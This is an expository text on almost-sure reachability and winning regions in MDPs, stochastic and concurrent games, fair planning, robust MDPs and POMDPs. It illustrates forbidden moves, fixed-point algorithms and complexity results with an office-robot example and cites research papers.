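A controller that must win almost surely can't take any risk of leaving the almost-sure winning region before it reaches the target. Suppose its strategy has a positive probability of doing so. Then some history with probability *q* > 0 ends in a state *s* outside the region without having visited the target. After that history, the strategy reaches the target with some probability *r* < 1, because no strategy wins almost surely from a state outside the region. The strategy therefore fails with probability at least *q*(1 − *r*) > 0.

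For example, suppose the robot tosses a coin twenty times before its first move, enters the corridor if every toss lands heads, and otherwise keeps trying the door. It enters the corridor with probability about one in a million and fails with probability about one in two million, so it does not win almost surely.

In an MDP, an action is a forbidden move if any of its possible outcomes, however unlikely, lies outside the winning region.

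### Computing the region with two loops

The algorithm for finding the region uses two nested loops. The outer loop maintains a candidate set *Y*, which at first contains every state. The inner loop grows a set *X* from the target, and adds a state if the controller has an action there that meets two conditions:

- Every possible outcome of the action lies in *Y*.
- At least one possible outcome lies in *X*.

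When *X* stops growing, the outer loop deletes from *Y* every state that is not in *X*, and the inner loop starts again from the target. The algorithm stops when no states are left to delete.

Doyen and van den Bogaard (2022), in *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes*, write the whole computation as a single formula, where *T* is the target:

ν*Y*. μ*X*. *T* ∪ APre(*Y*, *X*)

Here APre(*Y*, *X*) is the set of states with an action that meets both conditions. The symbol μ means a least fixed point, which we find by growing the empty set, and ν means a greatest fixed point, which we find by shrinking the set of all states. The result is the largest set of states from which the controller can reach the target with positive probability while staying in the set with certainty.

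For the office without stairs, the computation takes three outer rounds.

| Outer round | Candidate set *Y* | Order in which states join *X* | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall, door, corridor, goal, off | Goal, then door and corridor, then hall | Off |
| 2 | Hall, door, corridor, goal | Goal, then door, then hall | Corridor |
| 3 | Hall, door, goal | Goal, then door, then hall | None |

The first round deletes only "off", the one state with no path to the goal. The corridor survives because it may lead to the goal and "off" is still a candidate. In the second round, "off" is no longer a candidate, so the corridor has an outcome outside *Y* and fails the first condition. The door also has two outcomes, but both are still candidates.

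The winning region is therefore the hall, the door and the goal, and the robot must not enter the corridor. When an adversary controlled the door, the region contained only the goal, and the robot had no forbidden moves.

One deletion can lead to another. Suppose the building also has a lift that stops at random at either the hall or the corridor. The second round keeps the lift because the corridor is still a candidate when that round begins. The third round deletes the lift because it may take the robot to the corridor, from which the robot cannot reach the goal with probability one.

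The same action must meet both conditions. Bertrand and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that has two actions in its starting state. The first leads to the target or a dead end with probability ½ each, and the second does nothing. After the first round deletes the dead end, the second action keeps the controller among the candidates and the first can reach the target, but neither does both, so the second round deletes the starting state. An algorithm that checked the two conditions separately would wrongly keep that state.

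### Why random choices are enough

Once we know the region, a simple strategy wins. In each state, the controller picks uniformly at random among the actions that are certain to keep it in the region. Gimbert, Mascle and Totzke call this a safe random walk in *Optimally Controlling a Random Population* (2024) and prove that it reaches the target with probability one.

When the algorithm stops, the inner loop has just added every state in the region. Each state therefore has a path to the target that uses only allowed actions. Let *B* be the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *p* the smallest positive probability in the MDP. A shortest path takes fewer than *B* steps. At each step, the controller picks the right action with probability at least 1/*A*, and chance then produces the right outcome with probability at least *p*. From any state in the region, the controller therefore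 reaches the target within *B* steps with probability at least

*c* = (*p*/*A*)ᴮ

If the play does not reach the target in these steps, it is still in the region, because allowed actions never leave the region. The same bound then applies to the next *B* steps, and so on. The probability of missing the target in *k* successive blocks of *B* steps is at most (1 − *c*)ᵏ, which tends to zero as *k* grows.

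The bound is usually far below the actual probability. With the stairs back in place, the office has six states and three actions, and *p* is ½, so the bound guarantees a 1 in 46,656 chance of success within six steps. A robot that chooses between the stairs and the door at random has at least a 31 in 32 chance from anywhere in the region. The proof works with any positive bound that stays the same from one attempt to the next.

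Against an adversary, a robot that stayed in the region could still postpone the goal forever. In the office without stairs, where chance replaces the adversary, every strategy that respects the constraint wins almost surely, because the robot can only keep trying the door, and the door eventually opens with probability one.

This is not true of every MDP. If the robot could also wait in the hall, waiting would be an allowed action, but a robot that always waited would never arrive. The progress requirement would then rule out some strategies that never make a forbidden move. A safe random walk would still meet the requirement, because the robot would try the door on about half of its turns in the hall. Bertrand and colleagues show that the controller can also win without randomising, by using a positional strategy that always picks an allowed action with some chance of bringing the play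 closer to the target.

The argument relies on the number of states being finite. For example, a token on the whole numbers that moves up by one with probability ⅔ and down by one with probability ⅓ always has a path to zero, but if it starts at one, it reaches zero with probability only ½. The path back gets longer as the token drifts upwards, so no single positive lower bound on the probability of reaching zero holds for every state.

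Gimbert and colleagues use safe random walks to control populations. A controller broadcasts one message at a time to many identical agents, each agent responds at random, and the controller must bring them all to a target state. In one example, the controller repeats message *a* until exactly one agent is in a certain middle state. It then sends message *b*, which moves that agent at random to one of two states. In one of these, *a* moves the agent to the target and *b* moves it to a dead end, while in the other the effects are reversed.

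If the controller sends *b* while two agents are in the middle state, they may end up in different states, and then any message sends one of them to the dead end. The goal therefore implies the constraint that the controller never sends *b* with more than one agent in the middle state. The controller can bring any number of agents to the target almost surely by repeating the procedure. An adversary who chose the agents' responses could defeat the controller by keeping them all in the starting state.

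If the controller followed a stricter rule and never sent *b* while any agent was in the middle state, every agent would stay out of the dead end, but none could get from the starting state to the target. A random walk wins only if the allowed actions leave a path to the target from every state it can visit.

### No state comes arbitrarily close to certainty

A state is limit-sure winning if, for every ε > 0, the controller has a strategy that reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε. In a finite MDP, this is equivalent to almost-sure winning, even though the definition allows a different strategy for each ε and does not require any of them to succeed with probability one.

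Let *n* be the number of states and α the smallest positive transition probability. Doyen and van den Bogaard prove that from any state outside the almost-sure winning region, every strategy misses the target with probability at least αⁿ.

The proof follows the order in which the algorithm deletes states. A state deleted in the first round has no path to the target, so every strategy fails from there. Now consider a state deleted in a later round, and any action available there. There are two possibilities:

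- The action has a possible outcome that an earlier round deleted.
- All its outcomes are states that the same round deleted.

Otherwise, all its outcomes would have been candidates and at least one would have survived, so the inner loop would have kept the state. A play from this state can therefore either stay forever among the states deleted in the same round and miss the target, or at some point take an action that has at least an α chance of leading to a state deleted in an earlier round, where the same reasoning applies. There are at most *n* rounds of deletion, so the probability of failure is at least αⁿ. The algorithm therefore never deletes a winning state.

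The value of a state is therefore either one or at most 1 − αⁿ. Chatterjee and Henzinger report that limit-sure and almost-sure winning also coincide in games against an opponent, provided the players take turns. If the players move simultaneously, the two notions can differ, and a controller may be able to reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to one but not equal to one.

### One chance in a billion

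The algorithm checks only whether each outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues therefore replace the MDP with a graph of its possible transitions, without their probabilities, in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025). They note that even a very unlikely transition can make almost-sure success impossible.

In the office without stairs, suppose the supervisor switches the robot off on only one in a billion trips through the corridor, while the door opens on only one in a billion attempts. The corridor would take the robot to the goal with probability 0.999999999. But a robot that must succeed with probability one still has to use the door, which will take two billion moves on average, or about 63 years at one move per second. Requiring success with probability at least 0.999 would permit the corridor, but that would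 be a different goal with a different constraint.

The region stays the same if the chance of a switch-off rises from one in a billion to nine in ten, but if the chance falls to zero, the corridor joins the region and the robot may use it. A designer can therefore get every probability badly wrong and still compute the right region, as long as the model correctly lists which outcomes are possible. That list is hard for a controller to learn from experience, because a rare outcome may never occur in a limited number of trials.

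### What the computation costs

The inner loop takes time proportional to the number of transitions. Each outer round except the last deletes at least one state, so there are at most as many rounds as states, and the total running time is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) gives the same bound for parity goals, a broader class that includes reaching a target infinitely often. If the controller knows only that the true MDP is one of several candidates, the paper's algorithm for almost-sure reachability takes time exponential in the number of candidates.

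Deciding whether a state is almost surely winning is P-complete, as is deciding whether a player can force a visit in a game graph. Bertrand and colleagues describe a proof that translates logical circuits into MDPs. An OR gate becomes a state where the controller chooses one of the gate's two inputs, and an AND gate becomes a state where chance picks each input with probability ½. The targets are the inputs fixed as "true". The controller wins almost surely from a gate exactly when the gate's output is true. Chance has the same effect here as an adversary, because it may pick either input of an AND gate and a circuit has no loops that would allow another try. Both inputs must therefore be true.

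The number of states is often the main obstacle. In the population problem, each additional agent multiplies the number of joint states. Gimbert and colleagues show that deciding whether the controller can win for every population size is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for this problem needs exponential time in the worst case.

Many large systems consist of smaller parts, and van der Vegt and colleagues use this structure to avoid building the full MDP. They study Büchi goals, which require the play to visit a target infinitely often. Their results also apply to reaching a target once, because we can make every target state absorbing, so that a play that reaches one stays there forever.

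Each part has entrances and exits, and the exits of one part connect to the entrances of others. For each entrance, the method considers local strategies that always keep an exit or a target state within reach. It records which exits the play might leave by under each strategy, and whether the play might visit a target state on the way. On an office floor, for example, one strategy might lead only to the next floor, while another might lead to either the next floor or a dead end. Whether the second strategy is acceptable depends on the rest of the building.

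The first of their two algorithms computes every possible combination of these facts for each part and then joins the parts. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of exits, but only polynomially with the number of parts. With exact probabilities, the computation can take more than polynomial time even if the number of exits per part is fixed.

The second algorithm runs in polynomial time by applying the two nested loops to entrances instead of individual states. It starts with the local strategy that keeps the most exits open at each entrance, and deletes the entrances from which the play can't reach a target. It then recomputes the local strategies to avoid exits leading to deleted entrances, and repeats until nothing changes. To find the strategy that keeps the most exits open, it randomises over all moves that stay in the part's winning region. If the same part occurs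 several times, as with identical floors, the algorithm can reuse earlier results. The paper proves both algorithms correct but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much time they save on real systems.

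## Adversarial, random and cooperative environments compared

In the office without stairs, the robot had no forbidden moves against an adversary, but it had one when chance controlled the door and the corridor. The graph was the same in both cases, and only the source of the environment's moves differed. If the environment instead helps the robot, the robot can reach the goal whenever some path leads there.

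### One graph, three winning regions

By definition, the sure region lies inside the almost-sure region, which lies inside the positive winning region. The positive winning region is the same as the cooperative region. Along any finite path to the target, chance has a positive probability of making the moves a helper would make. Conversely, if a strategy has a positive probability of success, at least one of its plays reaches the target, and a helper could follow that play.

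For the office without stairs, the three assumptions give these results:

| Environment | Winning region | Forbidden moves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Goal | None |
| Random | Goal, door, hall | Hall to corridor |
| Cooperative | Goal, door, hall, corridor | None |

The first and last rows have no forbidden moves, for opposite reasons. Against an adversary, the robot can't guarantee reaching the goal from the hall, so no move can lose that guarantee. In a cooperative environment, the robot can still reach the goal after taking either exit from the hall.

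When the winning region shrinks, a controller state that remains inside it has at least as many forbidden moves as before, because every move that leaves the larger region also leaves the smaller one. A state that is no longer in the region has no forbidden moves, because the controller can no longer guarantee reaching the goal from there.

We can see the prohibitions accumulate by putting the stairs back and adding a revolving door, where the environment either lets the robot through to the goal or keeps it turning. The robot can now win from the hall under all three assumptions. With a cooperative environment, it may go anywhere. If the environment moves at random, the robot must avoid the corridor, and against an adversary it must also avoid the revolving door.

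Positive winning requires even less than the cooperative row suggests, because the controller only needs some path to the target to have positive probability. A controller that tosses a coin to choose between the stairs and a dead end reaches the goal half the time, so it wins positively even though one of its moves leaves the region.

### Strong, strong cyclic and weak plans

Researchers in AI planning arrived at the same three notions. In their models, an action can have several possible outcomes, often without known probabilities. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan:

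- A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal.
- A strong plan is guaranteed to reach it.
- A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. Every execution always has a possibility of ending, and if it ends, it does so at the goal.

In the office without stairs, "take the corridor" is a weak plan and "try the door until it opens" is a strong cyclic plan, but no strong plan exists. Weak plans correspond to cooperative reachability, strong cyclic plans to almost-sure winning, and strong plans to sure winning.

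A plan is strong cyclic if, from every state it might lead to, some continuation of the plan reaches the goal. This definition does not involve probability. The safe random walk of the previous section also met this condition, because its allowed actions always left a path to the target.

### When an adversary has to be fair

A strong cyclic plan fails if the door sticks forever. Planning researchers usually rule this out by assuming that the environment is fair, which roughly means that every possible outcome eventually occurs if the controller keeps trying. *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* (D’Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina, 2018) shows that the exact definition of fairness matters.

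In their example, an agent wants two coins to show heads. It picks up both, flips the first and then the second, and starts again if either shows tails. Suppose fairness only means that flipping a coin infinitely often gives both heads and tails infinitely often. The results could then alternate forever between heads–tails and tails–heads. Each coin satisfies the assumption, but the agent never gets two heads.

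The definition therefore has to apply to each state separately. If the controller takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome must follow infinitely often. This excludes the alternating sequence, in which the second coin always lands tails when the first shows heads.

With this definition, D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that the strong cyclic plans are exactly those that reach the goal on every fair play. Suppose a fair play under a strong cyclic plan never reached the goal. Because there are finitely many states, some state would occur infinitely often, and the plan would leave a path from it to the goal. By fairness, the first step of that path would also occur infinitely often, then the second, and so on, so the play would reach the goal, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if a plan could lead to a state with no path to the goal, some fair play would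 pass through that state and never reach the goal.

A fair adversary gives the same winning region as chance. When chance makes the moves, the play is fair with probability one, so a strategy that wins on every fair play wins almost surely. Conversely, if the controller can win almost surely from a state, it can do so with a positional strategy. That strategy is a strong cyclic plan, so it wins on every fair play. Because the winning regions are the same, the same moves are forbidden.

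For other goals, fairness can be weaker than chance. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) considers three states in a row. From the left or right state, the token always moves to the middle, and from the middle it moves to either side. If chance picks the side, then with probability one the token will eventually go from left to middle and straight back to left. A fair adversary can prevent this by alternating between left and right. The paper identifies several published planning algorithms that do not account for this difference.

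The difference can reappear even when the goal is only to reach a target. Aminof and colleagues state that the two notions agree for every strategy with finite memory, but this is true only for positional strategies. Suppose the controller can also move from the left state to a target, but does so only if the token was on the left two steps earlier. This strategy needs little memory and wins almost surely against chance, but a fair adversary that alternates sides defeats it. The winning region stays the same, because the controller could instead move to the target on its first visit to the left state.

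A designer can also assume fairness for only part of the environment. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (2022) applies the assumption to individual arrows, called "live edges". If the play visits the starting state of a live edge infinitely often, the environment must take that edge infinitely often. According to *Doubly Fair Parity Games* (2023), for almost-sure winning, a game with random moves is the special case in which the fair arrows are exactly those leaving random states.

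In the office without stairs, if the door is fair and the supervisor is an adversary, the robot can win from the hall and the corridor is forbidden, just as when chance controls both. If the door is an adversary and the supervisor acts at random, the robot can win only from the goal itself, because the door may stay shut forever and the corridor may lead to "off". Fairness helps at the door because the robot can try again after a failed attempt. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) lets planners state and combine fairness assumptions, which many earlier tools had built in.

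### Games with both an opponent and chance

A turn-based stochastic game models a system that faces both an opponent and chance. In each state, the controller or the opponent picks the next move, or the move is random. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) defines two attractors for such games. A random state joins the sure attractor only when all its successors have joined, as if the opponent picked the move. It joins the positive attractor as soon as one successor has, as if the controller picked the move. An opponent's state joins either attractor only when all its successors have.

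When a game includes chance, sometimes neither side can guarantee a win. If the office door opens at random, the robot in the hall can't be certain of getting through, and an opponent who wants to keep it out can't be certain of stopping it. Chatterjee and Henzinger report that a weaker form of determinacy still holds, in which the highest winning probabilities the two sides can achieve add up to one.

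A designer may also want different guarantees for different goals. Doyen and Guha associate sure winning with critical requirements and almost-sure winning with good performance in a random environment. They study strategies that provide both guarantees at once. For example, suppose the robot delivers parcels forever in an office with stairs and a door, and each attempt to open the door succeeds with probability ½. Every parcel must surely arrive, and the robot must almost surely use the stairs only finitely often.

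It can achieve both by trying the door up to *n* times for the *n*th parcel before taking the stairs. Every parcel then arrives after a limited number of moves, even if the door never opens. The probability of taking the stairs on the *n*th trip is (½)ⁿ, so the expected total number of trips by the stairs is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The actual number is therefore finite with probability one.

The robot needs an unbounded counter. With finite memory, it would have to stop trying the door after some fixed number of attempts, so it would take the stairs infinitely often with probability one. Doyen and Guha give an algorithm that constructs such combined strategies when there is also an opponent.

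### When an adversary picks the probabilities

Engineers usually estimate probabilities from samples, so they may know only that each one lies in some range. A robust MDP represents this uncertainty by giving every action a set of possible probability distributions. Each time the controller acts, an adversary sees the action and picks a distribution from that action's set, and the outcome is then drawn at random from that distribution.

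Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, compute the almost-sure region of such a model by repeatedly removing states:

1. Find the states from which the controller cannot force a positive probability of reaching the target.
2. Add every state from which the adversary can force a positive probability of reaching one of those states.
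3. Remove all these states, along with every action that might lead to one of them, and start again.

The algorithm stops when the first step finds nothing. In an example from the paper, *s₅* is the target and *s₄* is a dead end. From *s₁*, *s₂* and *s₃*, one action leads either to the target or to the next state in the row. The adversary can shift the probabilities of these two outcomes by about 0.14 from ½. In *s₁* and *s₂*, the controller can also stay in the same state.

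The first round removes *s₄*, and also *s₃*, whose only action might lead to *s₄*. In the second round, *s₂* loses the action that might lead to *s₃*. It can then only stay put, so the algorithm removes it, and then removes *s₁* in the third round. Only the target remains, even though a controller starting in *s₁* can reach it with probability at least 0.73 whatever the adversary picks. A longer row would need more rounds.

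The winning region depends less on the size of each probability range than on whether the adversary can make a helpful outcome impossible or a harmful one possible. If the office door opens with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the robot can still win from the hall without stairs. If the range is 0 to 0.7, the adversary can keep the door shut forever. If the probability of a switch-off in the corridor can be anything from 0 to 0.1, the corridor is forbidden, because the adversary can pick a positive value.

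The ranges must also include their endpoints. Suppose the adversary could pick any probability above zero for the door, but not zero itself. It could pick ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on, and the door would stay shut forever with probability about 0.58. Asadi and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the sets of distributions are compact, meaning bounded and containing their limits. They then prove that almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide, as they do in ordinary MDPs.

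Asadi and colleagues compared the new algorithm with an earlier method on grids with slippery ground and on standard MDP benchmarks, with a limit of 60 seconds per problem. The new algorithm solved 426 problems and the earlier method solved 81. These totals overstate the gap, because the earlier method could not represent one of the three types of uncertainty. On the 288 problems that both methods could represent, the new algorithm solved 283 and the earlier method solved 81. The earlier method also computes a long-run average, which is more information than a yes-or-no answer about certainty. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, computes the exact probability of success that the controller can guarantee.

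### Simultaneous moves

Players who move at the same time can't react to each other's current choice, so a controller may gain by being unpredictable. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman's *Concurrent Reachability Games* illustrates this with two snowball games.

In the first, one player throws a snowball at the left or right window while the other stands behind one of them, and they repeat this until the snowball hits. No fixed sequence of throws is certain to work, because the other player could be behind the other window every time. But a player who chooses the window by tossing a coin before each throw has a ½ chance of hitting each time, and so wins almost surely, after two rounds on average.

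The second game, hide-or-run, separates almost-sure from limit-sure winning. Player 1 is hiding behind a hill and wants to get home, and player 2 has a single snowball. Their choices in each round lead to these results:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | They play another round | Player 1 is safe and can go home |
| Player 1 runs | Player 1 gets home | The snowball hits player 1, who loses |

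Suppose player 1 runs with a small probability ε in each round. If player 2 throws, the snowball hits only if player 1 runs in that same round, which has probability ε. If player 2 never throws, player 1 eventually runs and gets home. Player 1 therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − ε, and can bring this as close to one as desired.

No strategy gets player 1 home with probability one. If player 1 never runs before the throw, player 2 can wait forever. Otherwise there is a first round in which player 1 might run, and player 2 can throw in that round. Player 2 can also keep the probability below one without knowing player 1's strategy, by waiting in round *k* with probability 2 to the power −1/2ᵏ. Player 2 then might throw in any round, but has probability ½ of never throwing. This strategy requires player 2 to count the rounds. If player 2 had only finite memory, player 1 would have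 a strategy that got home with probability one.

A player who must win almost surely can't run, because the snowball might hit, but without running the player can't be sure of getting home. A player who only needs to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 has to run at some point and accept some risk of leaving the winning region. For this player, the implied constraint limits the probability of running instead of forbidding it.

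The algorithm for limit-sure winning makes the same trade-off. For each state, it checks whether the controller can make the probability of progress arbitrarily large relative to the probability of leaving the current set of candidate states. In hide-or-run, this ratio is (1 − ε)/ε in the worst case, when player 2 throws. It grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the hiding place belongs to the limit-sure region.

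Greater certainty takes longer, since player 1 waits 1/ε rounds on average if player 2 never throws. De Alfaro and colleagues show that this trade-off is typical of states that are limit-sure but not almost-sure winning, where the expected time to reach the goal has no bound. The controller can bound the expected time from almost surely winning states, and the time itself from surely winning states. The algorithm for the sure region takes linear time, and the other two take quadratic time.

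### What a wrong model costs

In the office with stairs and a revolving door, mistaken assumptions have these effects:

| The designer assumes | The environment is | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary | Random | The robot avoids the revolving door unnecessarily |
| Chance | Adversarial | The robot may enter the revolving door and never get out |
| Cooperation | Random or adversarial | The robot may enter the corridor and be switched off |

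A strategy that wins against an adversary also wins against chance or a helper, so when such a strategy exists, wrongly assuming an adversary never causes a failure. But Camacho and McIlraith note in *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption* that many planning problems have no such strategy, which planners call a strong solution. A designer who insists on one would then have to give up a task that the controller could complete in practice.

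Camacho and McIlraith also show that assuming fairness can lead to a poor plan. Block A is on top of block B, and a robot must get A onto the table. Its gripper sometimes drops the block onto the table when trying to pick it up. One strong cyclic plan is to pick up A, put it back on B, and repeat until the gripper drops it. If the gripper stops dropping blocks, this plan never reaches the goal. A better plan is to pick up A and put it on the table, which works whether or not the gripper drops it. Their method labels each outcome according to whether the plan may rely on it, so a designer can exclude plans that depend on faults.

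It is reasonable to model an environment as random when each attempt has its own chance of succeeding and that chance does not shrink towards zero. Doyen and Guha give the example of resending a message over a network that loses each copy with a fixed probability below one. Trying again doesn't help with a door that someone has locked, because every attempt fails for the same reason, even if it was a matter of chance whether the door was locked that day.

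Fairness is a liveness property, since any finite series of failures could still continue into a fair play. A robot stuck in the revolving door therefore never gets proof that the fairness assumption was wrong. But if the designer assumes a specific probability, a long series of failures is strong evidence against it.

An adversarial model makes the fewest assumptions, so it is a sensible starting point when failure would be serious. If the task is impossible under this model, the designer can assume fairness for individual parts of the environment until the winning region contains the starting state. In the office without stairs, the designer only needs to assume that the door is fair and needn't assume anything about the supervisor. Each assumption needs its own justification, and the controller must not be able to make it false through its own moves. People are especially hard to classify,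 because a supervisor who has reasons for using the switch doesn't act at random but isn't necessarily an opponent.

A cooperative model is appropriate when the other party has agreed to help, or when the designer controls both sides. It is also useful for finding dead ends, because a state outside the cooperative region has no path to the target. A controller that guarantees the goal surely or almost surely must not move to such a state, whether the environment is adversarial, random or cooperative. The designer can find these forbidden moves from the graph alone, before deciding how to model the door or the supervisor.

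## When the controller cannot see the full state

So far we have assumed that the controller has access to its exact state. A real robot has to infer its state from its sensors, and two places may produce the same readings. The implied constraint then depends on the controller's information as well as its state, and can require the controller to gather more information before acting.

### What the controller considers possible

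A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which each state produces an observation. The controller sees only these observations and its own actions, so it must behave the same way after any two histories that look the same.

The controller can compute a belief from what it has observed, assigning a probability to each state the system might be in. For almost-sure reachability, it needs only the belief support, the set of states with positive probability. A strategy that reaches the target with probability one from a belief must do so from every state in the support, however unlikely. Two beliefs with the same support are therefore either both winning or both losing.

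The controller updates the support after each action and observation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) defines the new support as the set of states that the action could have led to from some state in the old support and that could have produced the new observation. This rule uses only the graph of possible transitions and observations, so the controller doesn't need to know any probabilities.

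### Two rooms that look alike

Suppose the office robot starts in one of two rooms that look identical, A and B, with equal probability. In room A, the left door leads to the goal and the right door to a pit. In room B, it is the other way round.

If the robot cannot see the room number, its belief support is {A, B}. If it goes left with probability *p*, it reaches the goal with probability *p* from room A and 1 − *p* from room B. These probabilities average ½ for every *p*, so they cannot both equal one. The belief support is therefore losing, although the robot would win from either room if it could see the room number.

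If a support is winning, every smaller support inside it is also winning, because the same strategy still works. The union of two winning supports is winning only if a single strategy wins from both.

### Looking before acting

Now suppose the robot can also switch on a lamp, which shows the room number and leaves the robot where it is. The support {A, B} becomes winning, and the goal implies these constraints:

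| Belief support | Allowed actions | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | Lamp | Left, right |
| {A} | Left, lamp | Right |
| {B} | Right, lamp | Left |

Neither the lamp nor the room number is part of the goal, but the robot has to use the lamp before it chooses a door. If the robot could also wait, forbidding moves would only stop it from guessing, and the progress requirement would make it use the lamp eventually.

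Even if the lamp lights up on only one attempt in a hundred, the robot can keep trying and win almost surely, provided the lamp is never wrong. If the lamp always lights up but is wrong one time in ten, the robot cannot win almost surely. After three readings of "A", the probability of room A is 729/730, but room B is still possible, so the support is still {A, B}. The robot can make its chance of success as close to one as it likes by taking many readings and following the majority, but it can never reach one. Limit-sure and almost-sure winning therefore differ here, although they coincide in a finite MDP.

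This is a problem for machines that rely on learned perception, because a neural network may mislabel almost any image. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, show that a method based only on supports can then be too conservative to use. They instead estimate the error rates from labelled data and allow an action only if it is acceptable with at least a chosen probability, which is a weaker guarantee.

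A goal does not always require more information. If both rooms had a third door to the goal, the robot could take it without knowing which room it was in. Memory can also replace a sensor. In *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu (2017) describe an agent that starts at the left end of a row of three cells and must grab a treasure at the right end. It loses if it grabs in the wrong cell or hits a wall. With three memory states, it can succeed without a sensor by moving right twice and then grabbing. With only two, it needs a sensor that distinguishes the last cell. Their method searches for the smallest set of extra observations that makes almost-sure success possible with a given amount of memory. In the two rooms, no amount of memory would help, because the robot never receives the information it needs.

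### Winning regions made of supports

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) computes winning regions of belief supports instead of states. The goal is to reach a target while avoiding bad states. A support is a target only if all its states are targets, and it is bad if any of its states is bad. As in an MDP, an action is forbidden if it might lead outside the region.

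*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a slippery grid, where each move takes it one or two cells. The robot might be in either of two neighbouring cells, and an obstacle lies two cells east of the second. Moving east is forbidden because the robot could hit the obstacle from the second cell, even though it could not from the first.

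Junges and colleagues call a region deadlock-free if every support in it has an action that is certain to keep the controller inside. This is enough for a safety goal. For a reachability goal, the region must also be productive, meaning that from every support in it, some path leads to the target using only actions that are certain to keep the controller inside.

This path has to exist from every state in the support. Suppose the robot faces a door that is either sticky, opening with probability ½ on each attempt, or permanently locked. After a failed attempt, both are still possible, so the support stays the same. On a graph of supports, this looks like the sticky door in the earlier examples, with one arrow to the goal and another back to the start, but the robot never gets through if the door is locked. The paper's definition of "productive" mentions only paths between supports, so this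 case would satisfy it. The paper's algorithm rejects the case because it checks that each individual state has a successor closer to the target.

Any fair strategy that stays inside one of these regions reaches the target with probability one, by the paper's main theorem about them. Fairness here is a condition on the controller, not the environment. If a support recurs forever, the controller must take every allowed action there infinitely often. A controller that always picks each allowed action with a fixed positive probability is fair, and it wins for the same reason as the safe random walk in an MDP.

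A fixed schedule can be fair in this sense and still fail. Suppose the robot stands between a sticky door and a locked one, cannot tell which it is facing, and can either try the door in front of it or turn to the other. If it repeatedly tries once and then turns twice, it takes both actions infinitely often but always tries the same door, which may be the locked one. A robot that chooses at random between trying and turning gets through with probability one. The theorem therefore has to assume that the choices are random, as they are in most of the learning systems it is meant to cover.

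### Finding the region with a satisfiability solver

In principle, the two nested loops for MDPs also work here if they track the true state along with the support. But *n* states with the same observation can form 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so the full model is often too large to build.

Junges and colleagues instead look for simple strategies, whose choices depend only on the current observation. They describe such a strategy with logical variables for which actions it takes and which states it might visit, and give each state a rank. A solver then looks for values that meet three conditions:

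- The strategy never visits a bad state.
- If it might visit a state, it might also visit every possible successor under the actions it takes.
- Every state it might visit, other than a target, has a possible successor of lower rank.

From some supports, the controller needs a strategy with memory. In one example, a maze has a corridor along the top and three identical passages leading down from it. The goal is at the bottom of the middle passage, and there are bad states at the bottom of the other two. A robot that might be in the left or the right passage has to go up, across and then down the middle. But the middle passage looks the same as the other two, so a strategy without memory would have to go up in the middle passage too.

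To solve this, the algorithm first finds a simple strategy that wins from the two ends of the top corridor and stores it as a shortcut. It then finds a second strategy that goes up from the outer passages and takes the shortcut. Repeating this builds complex strategies out of simple ones. Every support the algorithm adds is winning, but it may stop before finding all the winning supports.

Junges and colleagues tested the method on 12 grid problems, and it finished on all of them within a 15-minute limit on one core of a laptop. The largest model had 13,021 states. Another model had only 816 states but about 7.7 × 10²⁵ belief supports, and solving it took under 13 minutes. They report that the regions matched the largest possible ones, although the exact method they used for comparison finished on only three problems. Carr and colleagues later handled environments about 100 times larger than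 earlier methods could by splitting models into parts and solving each one.

The problem with the most supports also involves gathering information. A robot must collect a valuable rock and deliver it, but some rocks are dangerous. It can be certain about a rock only after sampling it from a neighbouring cell, and it is forbidden from picking up a rock that may still be dangerous.

### What hidden states cost

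Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger prove in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) that deciding whether a controller can win almost surely in a POMDP is EXPTIME-complete, whereas the same problem takes polynomial time in an MDP. A winning strategy may also need memory exponential in the number of states.

If any path leads to the target, a controller that picks every action at random has some chance of following it, even if it sees nothing. Hidden states therefore leave the positive winning region unchanged and can only shrink the almost-sure region.

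Guarantees between these two are undecidable in general. This holds both for reaching the target with at least a given probability below one and for getting arbitrarily close to probability one. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) shows that such probabilities can be computed in exponential time if every state has some chance of being revealed to the controller.

### Several candidate models

Sometimes the controller can see its state but does not know which model of the world is correct. A multi-environment MDP represents this situation as several MDPs, called environments, with the same states and actions but different transitions. Since any of them could be the true one, the controller needs a single strategy that wins in all of them. The two rooms are an example if we treat them as one room with two possible floor plans.

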